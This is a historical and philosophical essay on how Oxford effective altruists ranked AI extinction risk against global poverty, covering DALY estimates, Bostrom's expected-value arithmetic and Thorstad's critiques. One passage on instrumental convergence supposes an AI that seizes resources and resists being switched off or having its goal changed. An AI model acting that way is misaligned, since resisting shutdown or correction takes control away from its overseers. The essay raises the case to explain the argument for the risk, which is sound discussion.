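# Oxford moral philosophers and the ranking of AI risk in early effective altruism, 2009–2015

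## Who the Oxford philosophers were and what they had to rank

Effective altruism is the project and social movement of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with the money and time people have. Between 2009 and 2015, a small group of moral philosophers in and around Oxford named it and founded several of its first charities. They also had to work out which problems most deserved the money and careers that the charities were attracting. Global poverty was the obvious candidate. The group also argued for years about where to rank a much stranger one, the danger that future artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity.

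Global poverty and human extinction were both concerns from the start. Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in November 2009, asked the public to pledge a tenth of their income and directed them towards charities that treated intestinal worms or handed out malaria nets. Ord also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied human extinction, among other things. MacAskill has recalled that when they first met, in the spring of 2009, Ord talked about worms, giving away most of his income and threats to humanity's survival, and that the last of these struck him as "literally insane". Some critics think the combination was deliberate. Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, contends that the movement had an AI agenda from the beginning, behind its public focus on poverty.

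### The people

Ord came to the subject through an examination essay he wrote as a graduate student at Oxford in 2005, on whether we ought to forgo a luxury whenever doing so would save someone's life. He came away resolved to give up most of his lifetime earnings. He finished his doctorate in 2009, and by 2012 he was a trustee of the group's umbrella charity and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. His work later shifted in the same direction as the movement's priorities. According to *Dr Toby Ord*, a staff profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he began with the ethics of global health and now works at the initiative on the long-term future, with a special focus on AI.

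MacAskill was a student on the graduate course Ord had taken when they met, and he had spent the previous summer raising money for an anti-poverty charity. He was then called Will Crouch, and much of his writing before about 2013 appeared under that name. He helped found three of the organisations described below and was managing director of Giving What We Can in 2011.

Nick Beckstead came from outside Oxford, as a doctoral student at Rutgers University in New Jersey. By July 2013 he had directed research at Giving What We Can, spent a summer as an analyst at the American charity evaluator GiveWell, joined the umbrella charity's board and become a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser lists these posts when introducing his interview with Beckstead about his dissertation, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. The dissertation argued that what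 matters most, in expectation, is how our descendants develop over the coming "millions, billions, and trillions of years".

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and directed it until it closed. His papers from 2002 and 2003 had already led a few philosophers to take up the subject of human extinction, and he published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Michelle Hutchinson was among the first people Giving What We Can planned to pay, and she became its executive director. 80,000 Hours (2017) introduced her on its podcast as a founding figure of the movement with an Oxford doctorate in applied ethics, on prioritisation and global health. Owen Cotton-Barratt has a doctorate in mathematics rather than philosophy and is interested in how to set priorities under great uncertainty, according to a profile by CSaP, the Centre for Science and Policy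 at Cambridge. He held research posts at the umbrella charity and at Bostrom's institute.

These six drew on the work of older philosophers. Peter Singer had argued since the 1970s that people in rich countries must give far more to those in extreme poverty, and both Ord and MacAskill were working from his arguments when they met. Derek Parfit, who supervised Ord's doctorate, ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by suggesting that human history may be only just beginning, which would make its premature end a very great loss. John Broome, then Oxford's professor of moral philosophy, supervised doctoral work by both Ord and MacAskill and had written extensively on how to weigh one life against another. Anyone who accepted Singer's idea that distance in space makes no moral difference could find in Parfit reasons to treat distance in time the same way, and so could come to worry about extinction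 through moral philosophy rather than science fiction.

### The organisations

The Future of Humanity Institute came first. Anders Sandberg (2024) describes its early years from the inside in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute began with three years' money from James Martin, a donor who thought this century would decide whether civilisation succeeded or failed. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available for that. Its members had long worried about AI, but AI became a main line of research only around 2010 and 2011. The institute then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. It closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had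 frozen its hiring and declined to renew its staff's contracts.

Giving What We Can followed in November 2009 with 23 members and had 64 a year later. It dealt only with global poverty. It has been an independent charity since August 2024.

In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started what became 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It advised people on how to do good through their careers but let them choose which problem to work on. It is now independent too, and in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) it announced that its new effort would focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

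Both charities wanted to employ staff, so they needed a legal parent, which in turn needed a name. *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, a later chapter by MacAskill, records that seventeen people chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism by vote in December 2011. *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* lists MacAskill, Ord, Beckstead and Hutchinson among the voters. The founders meant the name for legal paperwork, but the movement adopted it. The original charity has since become Effective Ventures, and today's Centre is a project inside it. *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre's progress report from early 2026, counts 66 core staff and sets out a plan to leave Effective Ventures that year.

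The Global Priorities Project was a joint venture of the Centre and Bostrom's institute. It was new in March 2014, when its lead researcher, Cotton-Barratt, described it to Katja Grace in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*. He expected it to try several kinds of work, mostly research on how to set priorities. It was still issuing reports in 2017.

In November 2012 the Centre comprised four organisations, according to *Responses to questions on donating to 80k, GWWC, EAA and LYCS*, a post MacAskill wrote for donors (wdmacaskill, 2012). Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, which grew out of Singer's book of that name, worked on global poverty and had no plans to change. Effective Animal Activism worked on animal welfare. 80,000 Hours was open to anything that might do a great deal of good. None of the four existed purely to reduce threats to humanity's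 survival, though MacAskill thought it "not unlikely" that the Centre would create such an organisation if people wanted it.

The four organisations were tiny. Their basic budgets in that post add up to about £287,000 for the seven quarters from spring 2012 to the end of 2013, and starting salaries were £18,000. Three trustees, MacAskill, Beckstead and Ord, reviewed each organisation every six months and divided the donations that were not earmarked for a particular one. Two of the three held posts at the Future of Humanity Institute by the middle of 2013. This arrangement gave a few people who talked to one another constantly a good deal of influence, but their discretion was limited because MacAskill's default was to split the unearmarked money in the same proportions as the earmarked money.

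By 2014 the overlap extended to the work. Niel Bowerman, writing on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, described a year of talks between the Centre for Effective Altruism and the British government, and named Ord, Beckstead, MacAskill and Cotton-Barratt among those who did most of the work. That year the same four wrote a report on unprecedented technological risks with Bostrom and two colleagues. In *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, Revathi Kumar (2016) described a recommended grant of $119,670 to Cotton-Barratt, the Centre's director of research, for research on uncertainty in AI safety.

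### The risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if everyone survived it. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would fall outside the definition if civilisation recovered. In this report, AI risk means the existential risk from AI systems that are far more capable than humans and have goals that conflict with ours.

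The case for taking that risk seriously rested on two claims, which Bostrom put into their standard form in a 2012 paper and again in *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a machine might understand human morality perfectly well and never act on it. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals give a capable agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has reason to acquire more computers, along with the energy and money to run them. It would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off or changed its goal, so it also has reason to resist both. None of this requires malice or consciousness. If such a system were also much better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people could lose control of their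 future because of a badly chosen objective. The two claims do not show that this is likely. Engineers might reliably choose good goals even though almost any goal is possible, and a system's reason to seek resources can be outweighed by other reasons. To show that the outcome is likely, the argument needs three further premises: that someone will build systems this capable, that those systems will pursue goals single-mindedly, and that a safe goal is hard enough to specify that the builders may fail.

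### Putting nets and extinction on one scale

Comparing two malaria charities is fairly straightforward because both produce the same kind of benefit, but comparing malaria with AI is much harder. Philosophers in the movement call the harder task cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problem areas by how much good extra resources would do in each. The *GPI Research Agenda* (2017), from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that took up the subject later, treats it as a research field in its own right.

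The group's main tool was expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Rescuing one person for certain has an expected value of one life. A one-in-a-hundred chance of rescuing two hundred people has an expected value of two lives, so a person who goes by expected value takes the gamble, even though it will probably fail.

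Applied to a catastrophe, the method yields a short formula. Suppose that the catastrophe has probability *p* if a donor keeps her money, and a slightly lower probability, *p* − Δ*p*, if she gives it away. Let *V* be the value at stake, that is, how much better things go if the catastrophe never happens. Her expected loss is *pV* without the gift and (*p* − Δ*p*)*V* with it. The gift is worth the difference:

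**value of a donation = *V* × Δ*p***

The original probability, *p*, no longer appears. A donor does not need to believe that the catastrophe is likely, only that her money makes it less likely. Still, her money cannot reduce the probability by more than *p*.

The same formula applies to malaria nets. *V* is the value of a child's life, Δ*p* is the fall in that child's chance of dying, and the donor adds up the products for every child protected. A hypothetical gift that protects 500 children and cuts each one's chance of dying by one in 500 saves one life in expectation. Researchers can check a figure like that by giving nets to some villages before others and counting the deaths.

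Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction. About seven billion people were alive at the time, so if a gift of the same size cut the chance of everyone's death by one in seven billion, it would match the nets in lives saved among people then living. Giving any weight to later generations makes the required cut even smaller. But nobody could observe the difference between a cut of one in seven billion and no cut, or a slight increase.

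The formula also simplifies the choice donors faced. A child who survives malaria goes on to affect other people, who affect others in turn, and Beckstead's dissertation held that donors must count these indirect effects. The formula is still useful for showing where people could disagree. *V* depends on how long humanity might last and on whether people who do not yet exist count at all. Δ*p* depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and on whether anyone could usefully work on the problem before dangerous AI existed. A donor could also accept both numbers and still refuse to base her giving on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

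## Why measured cost-effectiveness put global poverty first

Giving What We Can chose its first charities using the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), or DCP2, a report backed by the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Its contributors estimated the illness averted per dollar for about a hundred treatments and prevention programmes. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Giving What We Can started in 2009 with the programmes that had the best estimates in DCP2, then looked for organisations that seemed to run them competently. This led it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated nets, and to two charities that treat parasitic worms, the SCI Foundation and Deworm the World.

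### A price for a year of health

Nets prevent deaths and eye operations prevent blindness, so anyone comparing them needs a common unit. DCP2 used the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one year of healthy life lost. A person who dies five years early loses five DALYs. Ten years of deafness cost a further 3.33, because the scale Ord used puts the severity of deafness at a third, so someone who suffers both loses 8.33. To find out how cheaply a programme buys health, an economist divides its cost by the loss it prevents:

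**cost per DALY = cost of the programme ÷ DALYs prevented**

Researchers often turn the ratio round and quote the DALYs prevented per $1,000, so that a higher figure is better.

Ord (2013) makes the moral argument from these numbers in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*. He asks the reader to imagine a $40,000 budget for fighting blindness. That sum could train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, through operations that cost under $20 a patient. If people matter equally, the operations do over 2,000 times as much good, and a donor who pays for the dog wastes about 99.95 per cent of what the money could have achieved.

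Ord admitted that few health budgets allow that exact choice, so he then compared programmes against a single disease. DCP2 rated antiretroviral drugs for HIV about 50 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS. Preventing transmission from mother to child was five times as cost-effective as the drugs. Distributing condoms was about twice as cost-effective as that, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers about twice as cost-effective again. Education was 1,400 times as cost-effective as the surgery, though rich countries consider even the surgery good value.

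The 108 interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. Moving money from the worst intervention to the best would multiply the benefit by 15,000, and moving it from the median to the best would multiply it by 60. If a funder split its money equally among all 108, the top fifth of interventions would produce four-fifths of the benefit.

Ord accepted that fairness and rights matter, but argued that they rarely matter enough to offset differences this large. Equity may make it worse to treat a million people in a fairly affluent city than a million spread between the city and the poorer countryside, but not so much worse that 99 per cent of the value disappears. He answered doubts about the DALY in the same way. Reasonable disagreements about severity weights can change the total by as much as a factor of two, which makes little difference when the options differ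 by a factor of a hundred.

In the essay, which he addressed to people who control health budgets, Ord ranks health programmes against one another. He does not compare health with other causes, such as preventing human extinction. But such figures gave donors who could spend anywhere a strong reason to give abroad. 80,000 Hours later compared DCP2 with estimates for about 200 public health measures in Britain. Even the best 2.5 per cent of the British measures bought less health per pound than the average programme in poor countries.

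### Disputes over the figures

Singer repeated the guide-dog comparison in a 2013 TED talk, and effective altruists took it up in their introductory talks. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), a post on the movement's forum, pointed out that surgery can prevent blindness from trachoma but cannot reverse it. Many patients would also have kept their sight without surgery. The post cited a rough calculation by GiveWell that every 6 to 20 successful operations, at $20 to $60 each, prevent one case of blindness. On those figures, preventing a case costs between $120 and $1,200, so the price of a guide dog would prevent between 33 and 333 cases.

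Singer replied that he had misspoken when he said "curing" and that he had taken the comparison from Ord. A doctor specialising in infectious diseases, who disclosed that she was married to Ord, defended the estimate in part. The surgery treats trichiasis, a late stage of trachoma in which the eyelashes scrape the eyeball. She thought preventing one case probably took closer to two operations than ten, though good data were lacking, and she was comfortable with about $100 a case, or 400 cases for the price of one guide dog. Singer thought his point would be just as strong with 400 cases, or even 40, and it is as a point about where money goes furthest. The movement handled the number less well. GiveWell had warned readers to take its own trachoma figures "with extreme caution", but Giving What We Can quoted them without the warning.

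DCP2 had a worse problem, which was public two years before Ord's essay came out. In 2011 GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* traced the report's figure for treating intestinal worms back to the original spreadsheet and identified five errors. The spreadsheet used the number of children at risk of cognitive impairment instead of the number who had it, which exaggerated the cases twentyfold. It also used a figure meant for a million children in a calculation for about 209,000, which added a further factor of five. Two severity weights were swapped, so that losing a few IQ points counted as nearly as bad as blindness.

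Correcting the errors raised the estimated cost of deworming from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY. In Ord's units, the estimate fell from about 293 DALYs per $1,000, near the top of his range, to about 3, below his median. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic and put its own best estimate at $30 to $80 per DALY. Giving What We Can reviewed its deworming advice because of the errors. Ord's 2013 essay still used the full DCP2 range, but he allowed for mistakes by pointing out that a 150-fold gap would remain even if the best interventions were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better. The deworming estimate had been wrong by a factor of about 100, well beyond the factor of ten he allowed for. This error did not show that the other 107 estimates were wrong, but GiveWell had spent months writing to six scholars to check this one, and it found no sign that any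 independent expert had checked it before.

Nets held up better, and the Against Malaria Foundation was still among GiveWell's top charities more than a decade later. But DCP2 had estimated the return on nets at 90 DALYs per $1,000, and 80,000 Hours calculated from GiveWell's 2022 figures that the real return was about 6, some 15 times lower. Some of the fall came from charities using up the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to regression to the mean. A programme reaches the top of a list of unreliable estimates partly because it is good and partly because the errors favoured it, so a more careful estimate is usually lower.

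Allowing for this, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best 2.5 per cent of measurable programmes in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the average one, compared with 8 to 20 times in the raw data. The average is also a fairer baseline than the worst entry on the list, since it is what a donor choosing at random could expect to get. On these numbers, choosing carefully is still well worth a donor's time, but most donors would gain far less from it than the 15,000-fold difference suggests.

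### What AI risk could not supply

To rank a programme in this way, researchers need trials that show what it causes, a unit for measuring the result, and some assurance that the programme will keep working as well as it has. Aid workers had long disagreed about whether to charge a small fee for malaria nets, on the theory that people look after what they have paid for, until researchers tried both approaches and found that giving nets away worked better. But results do not always carry over from one place to another. 80,000 Hours quotes the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that the typical study result differs by almost 100 per cent from the average effect in similar earlier studies.

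There was much less evidence on the cost-effectiveness of work on AI risk. Trials were impossible, as for any threat of extinction, and there were no past cases to average. DALYs could in principle count the early deaths of everyone alive, but no study estimated how many DALYs would be averted by proving a theorem about how a machine might choose its goals. A donor could still put a guess into the expected-value formula, but no one had the data to tell whether it was wrong, even by a factor of 100.

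### The stated reasons for starting with poverty

Ord was already worried about human extinction when he launched Giving What We Can, a charity for the world's poor, but in early presentations he placed it in Singer's tradition. In April 2009, seven months before the launch, Arepo (2009) posted Ord's written introduction to the charity on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, under the title *An even more ambitious pledge*. Ord had based the introduction on a talk he was giving about the project. Arepo presented the scheme as more demanding than Singer's own pledge but based on the same reasoning.

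That reasoning goes back to Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which argued that people should give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. In *The Philosophy of Giving* (2012), Hamlett described how the charity had toned this down. By then 233 members had promised a tenth of their income, and the charity encouraged them to work out the lowest income on which they could live happily. Hamlett reduced its case to one principle: if you can do a lot of good without a large sacrifice, you ought to do it. When she asked why the duty should not begin with the poor at home, the charity answered that money goes much further in poor countries.

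So the demands argument relied on the cost-effectiveness figures. It is hard to refuse to save a life for the price of a coat, but easier if saving one costs as much as a house or if nobody knows whether the gift will work. A writer on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog admitted to having no especially good reply to Ord, at least on behalf of people with higher incomes, and promised to give at least £10,000 a year after meeting commitments to existing children.

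In the pledge on the charity's website in July 2011, members promised their money "to whichever organizations can most effectively use it to fight poverty in developing countries".

Ord also argued in his 2013 essay that people with very different moral views could accept the conclusion. Every plausible ethical theory gives some weight to consequences, he wrote, and paying for a better health programme violates nobody's rights. "Proponents of all ethical theories should therefore agree" on the moral importance of funding the most cost-effective ones. This goes a little too far. Persad notes in *Cost-Effectiveness in Animal Health* that other ethicists have criticised the use of cost-effectiveness. Someone who thinks that the worst-off have first claim on help, or that no number of small benefits can outweigh one person's death, will reject some of the rankings that DALYs produce. But the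 disagreement is narrow. A donor can support malaria nets without deciding whether people who do not yet exist have any claim on her, whereas she would have to decide that to accept the argument for putting extinction first.

Ord discussed the strength of the evidence more in his later recollections. Speaking about the movement's history in 2016, he observed that good information on cost-effectiveness had existed only since the 1990s, and that GiveWell and Giving What We Can had appeared almost as soon as they could have. This explains why a poverty charity of this type was possible in 2009. But it is a tidy account given seven years later, and it does not establish that Ord had weighed poverty against extinction at the time and judged the evidence decisive.

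Gleiberman offers a less flattering explanation, that giving to the poor earned the movement public credibility and brought in recruits, some of whom it could then interest in other causes. Part of her evidence is MacAskill's remark in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that the arguments about existential risk often convinced them later. The remark shows that he had noticed this path by then and approved of it, but it is weaker evidence about why anyone chose poverty three years earlier. Ord also did not conceal his interest in global catastrophic risks. DCP3's *Toby Ord*, a profile on the website of the successor to DCP2, lists these risks among the subjects he was exploring and describes Giving What We Can as a society "dedicated to the elimination of poverty in the developing world".

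### Cause neutrality

Effective altruists came to call their governing principle cause neutrality. A cause-neutral donor picks a problem because her money will do the most good there, not because she has a personal connection to it or has always given to it. The principle is a natural extension of Ord's essay. If it is a mistake to fund Kaposi's sarcoma without asking what the same money would do against HIV, it seems to be a mistake to fund global health without asking what the money would do elsewhere. Under the founding pledge, members were to find the most effective organisations, but only among those working on poverty, a restriction the charity dropped in late 2014. Todd had already stated the principle more broadly in 2012, when he told Hamlett that anyone who means to give should help the most people in the most effective ways they can.

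Ord urged funders to widen their search, ideally to all the interventions "which have been analyzed". But a cause-neutral donor seems to have little reason to stop there, since a lack of analysis is no evidence that a programme does little good. Smallpox eradication, Ord's own favourite example, cost about $1.5 billion and had saved more than 100 million lives by 2013, at under $15 each, which beat everything in DCP2. Yet nobody could have run a controlled trial of eradicating a disease worldwide, and the campaign might have failed. 80,000 Hours similarly complains that cost-effectiveness reviews nearly always leave out scientific research and political lobbying, although many of the greatest successes in the history of philanthropy came from work that was hard to measure.

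A cause-neutral donor can still discount a poor estimate, and because of regression to the mean she should probably discount it heavily. 80,000 Hours has estimated the size of this discount using a method from the researcher Greg Lewis. If estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, the interventions that look best are about half as good as they appear. If the correlation is 0.5, they are about fifty times worse than they appear. Nobody knew the correlation for AI risk. Ord could defend the DALY as a rough measure because he knew it was accurate to within a factor of two or so. A guess about the effect of AI research could be wrong by any factor, and the research might even do harm.

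Even a heavy discount does not automatically exclude AI risk. If its estimated cost-effectiveness is divided by fifty, or by ten thousand, AI risk still ranks first if the original estimate exceeded the next highest by more than that factor. Whether it did depends on how much humanity would lose by dying out.

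## How the size of the future made extinction the largest loss

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. If only deaths matter, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. The world held a little under five billion people in 1984, so the smaller war would kill about 4.7 billion of them and the larger one fewer than 50 million more.

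Parfit's reason was the length of the history still to come. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and even a delay of ten thousand years would be trivial beside what might follow, but the larger war would leave nobody to rebuild. Parfit thought this should trouble people who care more about science, art and moral progress as much as utilitarians, who would count the lost happiness.

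### Bostrom's estimates

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted the missing lives, which Parfit had not tried to do, though he began with a different loss, the lives that are never lived because space is settled late. Stars give off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people, and every year of delay wastes some of it. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars (ten trillion) and that each could support 10¹⁰ people (ten billion). That makes room for 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10²³ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so every second of delay loses more than 10¹³ lives.

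This was Bostrom's cautious figure. His bolder estimate counted human minds simulated on computers. He assumed that a civilisation could build a computer around each star that performs 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once, and each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives. The exact numbers did not matter to Bostrom as long as they were huge. His argument also relied on several moral premises: that these lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare counts no less because many other people exist, that a benefit does not lose much of its value merely by coming later, and that a life that never begins is a loss, which person-affecting views deny.

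In the second half of the paper, Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, although the first half seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or delay the settlement of space by only years or decades. Suppose the resources of space will last a billion years. A civilisation that starts using them ten million years late misses 1 per cent of that time. If its chance of never starting rises by one percentage point, it also loses 1 per cent of the value, in expectation. Because galaxies last longer than a billion years, Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry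 on the movement's forum, points out that later writers often use Bostrom's title for the loss of the whole future, when he meant the much smaller loss from delay.

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument can do without space travel and computer minds. He assumed, with Parfit, that the Earth has another billion habitable years, and supposed that a billion people live on it throughout. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He then asked what a tiny reduction in risk would be worth. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so the formula for the value of a donation, *V* × Δ*p*, gives:

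**10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives**

Even so small a change is worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from this, which he called maxipok. Under this rule, people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The name plays on maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin is useless here because humanity might die out whatever anyone does, so every act has much the same worst outcome.

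Maxipok ignores differences between the futures that avoid catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the problem with an imaginary choice. Terrorists have weapons that give humanity a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger but make civilisation 5 per cent worse at every later time. If *V* is the value of a future with neither extinction nor the government, the expected value is 0.99*V* without the government and 0.95*V* with it. Maxipok favours the government, which is the worse choice.

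Bostrom had partly answered this by writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they do, hardly any act changes the future by 5 per cent, and maxipok is the right rule. But it is hard to see why they should. A permanent dictator could make the future almost any degree of good or bad, depending on what he wanted. Beckstead's dissertation used a broader category, trajectory change, for any lasting change in how civilisation develops, with extinction as the extreme case. In his view, the size of the future is a reason to care about everything that lasts, so preventing extinction has to be weighed against improving institutions and values.

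### What £1 million would have to achieve

Take a donor with £1 million, and suppose that health charities could save 300 lives with it, at about £3,300 each. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, she can work out how far the same money would have to reduce the risk of extinction to do as much good:

**Δ*p* = 300 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁴**

This is about one chance in 33 trillion. If only the seven billion people then alive were counted, it would be about one chance in 23 million, so counting future generations lowers the threshold by a factor of 1.4 million.

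A hypothetical example shows why some people found this decisive. If £10 billion of research would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and every pound contributed equally, the donor's £1 million would cut the risk by one in a million, which is worth ten billion lives. Even if a sceptic divided that figure by a million, the research would still do about 30 times as much good as the health charities. 80,000 Hours suggested discounting poor estimates by a factor of only about fifty.

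The calculation is much less help to a donor who is unsure whether the research does any good. The research could plausibly cut the risk of extinction by 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, but it could also plausibly raise the risk by the same amount, perhaps by drawing attention to a dangerous technology, and a larger future makes that harm larger too. Other people refuse on principle to let such small probabilities decide where their money goes.

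### Saving lives to speed up progress

The comparison is also unfair to health charities, because it counts the distant effects of research but only the immediate effects of nets. In 2012, on LessWrong, a discussion website about rationality, MacAskill tried to count the distant effects of saving a life. He had invited readers there to consider donating to Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Some of them suggested that saving people's lives might cause more suffering to animals than it prevents in humans, because the people saved go on to eat meat.

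MacAskill replied that this had troubled him deeply for some time, but he had come to think it was not so bad, at least for utilitarians. He argued that saving a life in a poor country speeds up technological progress very slightly, which gives humanity slightly more time at the end of civilisation, when far more people will be alive. He thought such compounding effects made up almost all the benefit of saving a life and far outweighed the benefit to the person saved, and he cited the first half of *Astronomical Waste* in support.

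He was right, given Bostrom's figures. If each second of delay loses 10¹³ lives, then 300 lives are lost in about thirty trillionths of a second, and almost any acceleration would save more than that.

The second half of the paper makes it hard to argue that the donor's nets could match a reduction in extinction risk. If the future lasts a billion years, a second is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it, so bringing everything forward by a second is worth the same as cutting the risk of extinction by 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. To match a cut of one in a billion, the nets would have to bring the whole development of civilisation forward by a year. Matching even the much smaller cut of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ would take about 16 minutes. The world economy of 2012 produced £1 million in less than a second, so the donor's money would need an extraordinary return to achieve even that.

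A donor who accepts Bostrom's premises should therefore ask how saving a life affects the chance of extinction before asking how it affects the pace of progress. The answer is unclear, because a richer and healthier world might handle dangerous technology more carefully or might just build it sooner. MacAskill's argument also depends on civilisation ending on a date that progress does not change, such as when the stars burn out. If humanity is going to destroy itself with something it invents, inventing things sooner also brings the end forward, so faster progress gains no time.

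MacAskill was answering a worry about animals, not ranking causes. He may well have been right that the indirect effects of saving a life are much larger than the direct ones. But the case for bed nets had rested on direct effects that researchers could measure. A donor who gives the direct effects little weight and follows Bostrom's reasoning about the indirect ones will fund AI safety instead.

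### Risk that continues

All 10¹⁶ people will live only if humanity also survives every other danger of the next billion years. David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, built the main later objection to Bostrom's arithmetic on this point, in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He does not dispute the use of expected value or the worth of future lives. He borrows a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, which makes the expected value of the future:

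***v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r***

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent. The higher figure is close to the median estimate from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, which was 19 per cent for extinction by 2100.

Suppose a project halves this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent and does nothing about later centuries. People who survive this century can expect five centuries in total, counting this one. The project raises the value of the future from 0.8 × 5, or four centuries, to 0.9 × 5, or four and a half, a gain of half a century. Halving a risk of 2 per cent gains the same amount, because although the chance of survival rises by only one percentage point, survivors can expect 50 centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk would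 gain only one century.

Advocates of more work on existential risk usually stress how high the risk is. In this model a high risk does not strengthen their case, because it also shortens the future they hope to protect. Thorstad tried several changes to the model that might restore the enormous values. If the value of each successive century grows with the square of time, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century, and the same proportional cut to a 0.02 per cent risk is worth about five million times the present century. If value does not grow and the risk starts at 20 per cent, a project that reduced the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth five-ninths of a century.

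Bostrom's billion people with hundred-year lives amount to 10⁹ lives a century. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, surviving this century secures five centuries in expectation, or 5 × 10⁹ lives, rather than 10¹⁶. To match the 300 lives, the donor with £1 million must now cut this century's risk by 6 × 10⁻⁸, about two million times as much as before.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) made similar corrections to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's published estimate of the value of a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. On their most favourable assumptions, the programme would buy a year of human life for 12.5 cents. That cost rises to $50 if humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, and to $250 if the programme also works only in the present century.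 Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can do the same for about $100, which makes them more cost-effective than the programme if both assumptions hold.

### Whether the danger will pass

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a time of perils, when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid it. Thorstad accepts that if this period is short enough, much of the value of reducing risk is restored. If the risk is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under constant risk. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value falls back to a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends.

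He doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People worry about extinction because new technology is destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a colony on Mars would hardly stop a machine clever enough to take over the Earth. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser are vague about how this will happen and how much safer it would make us.

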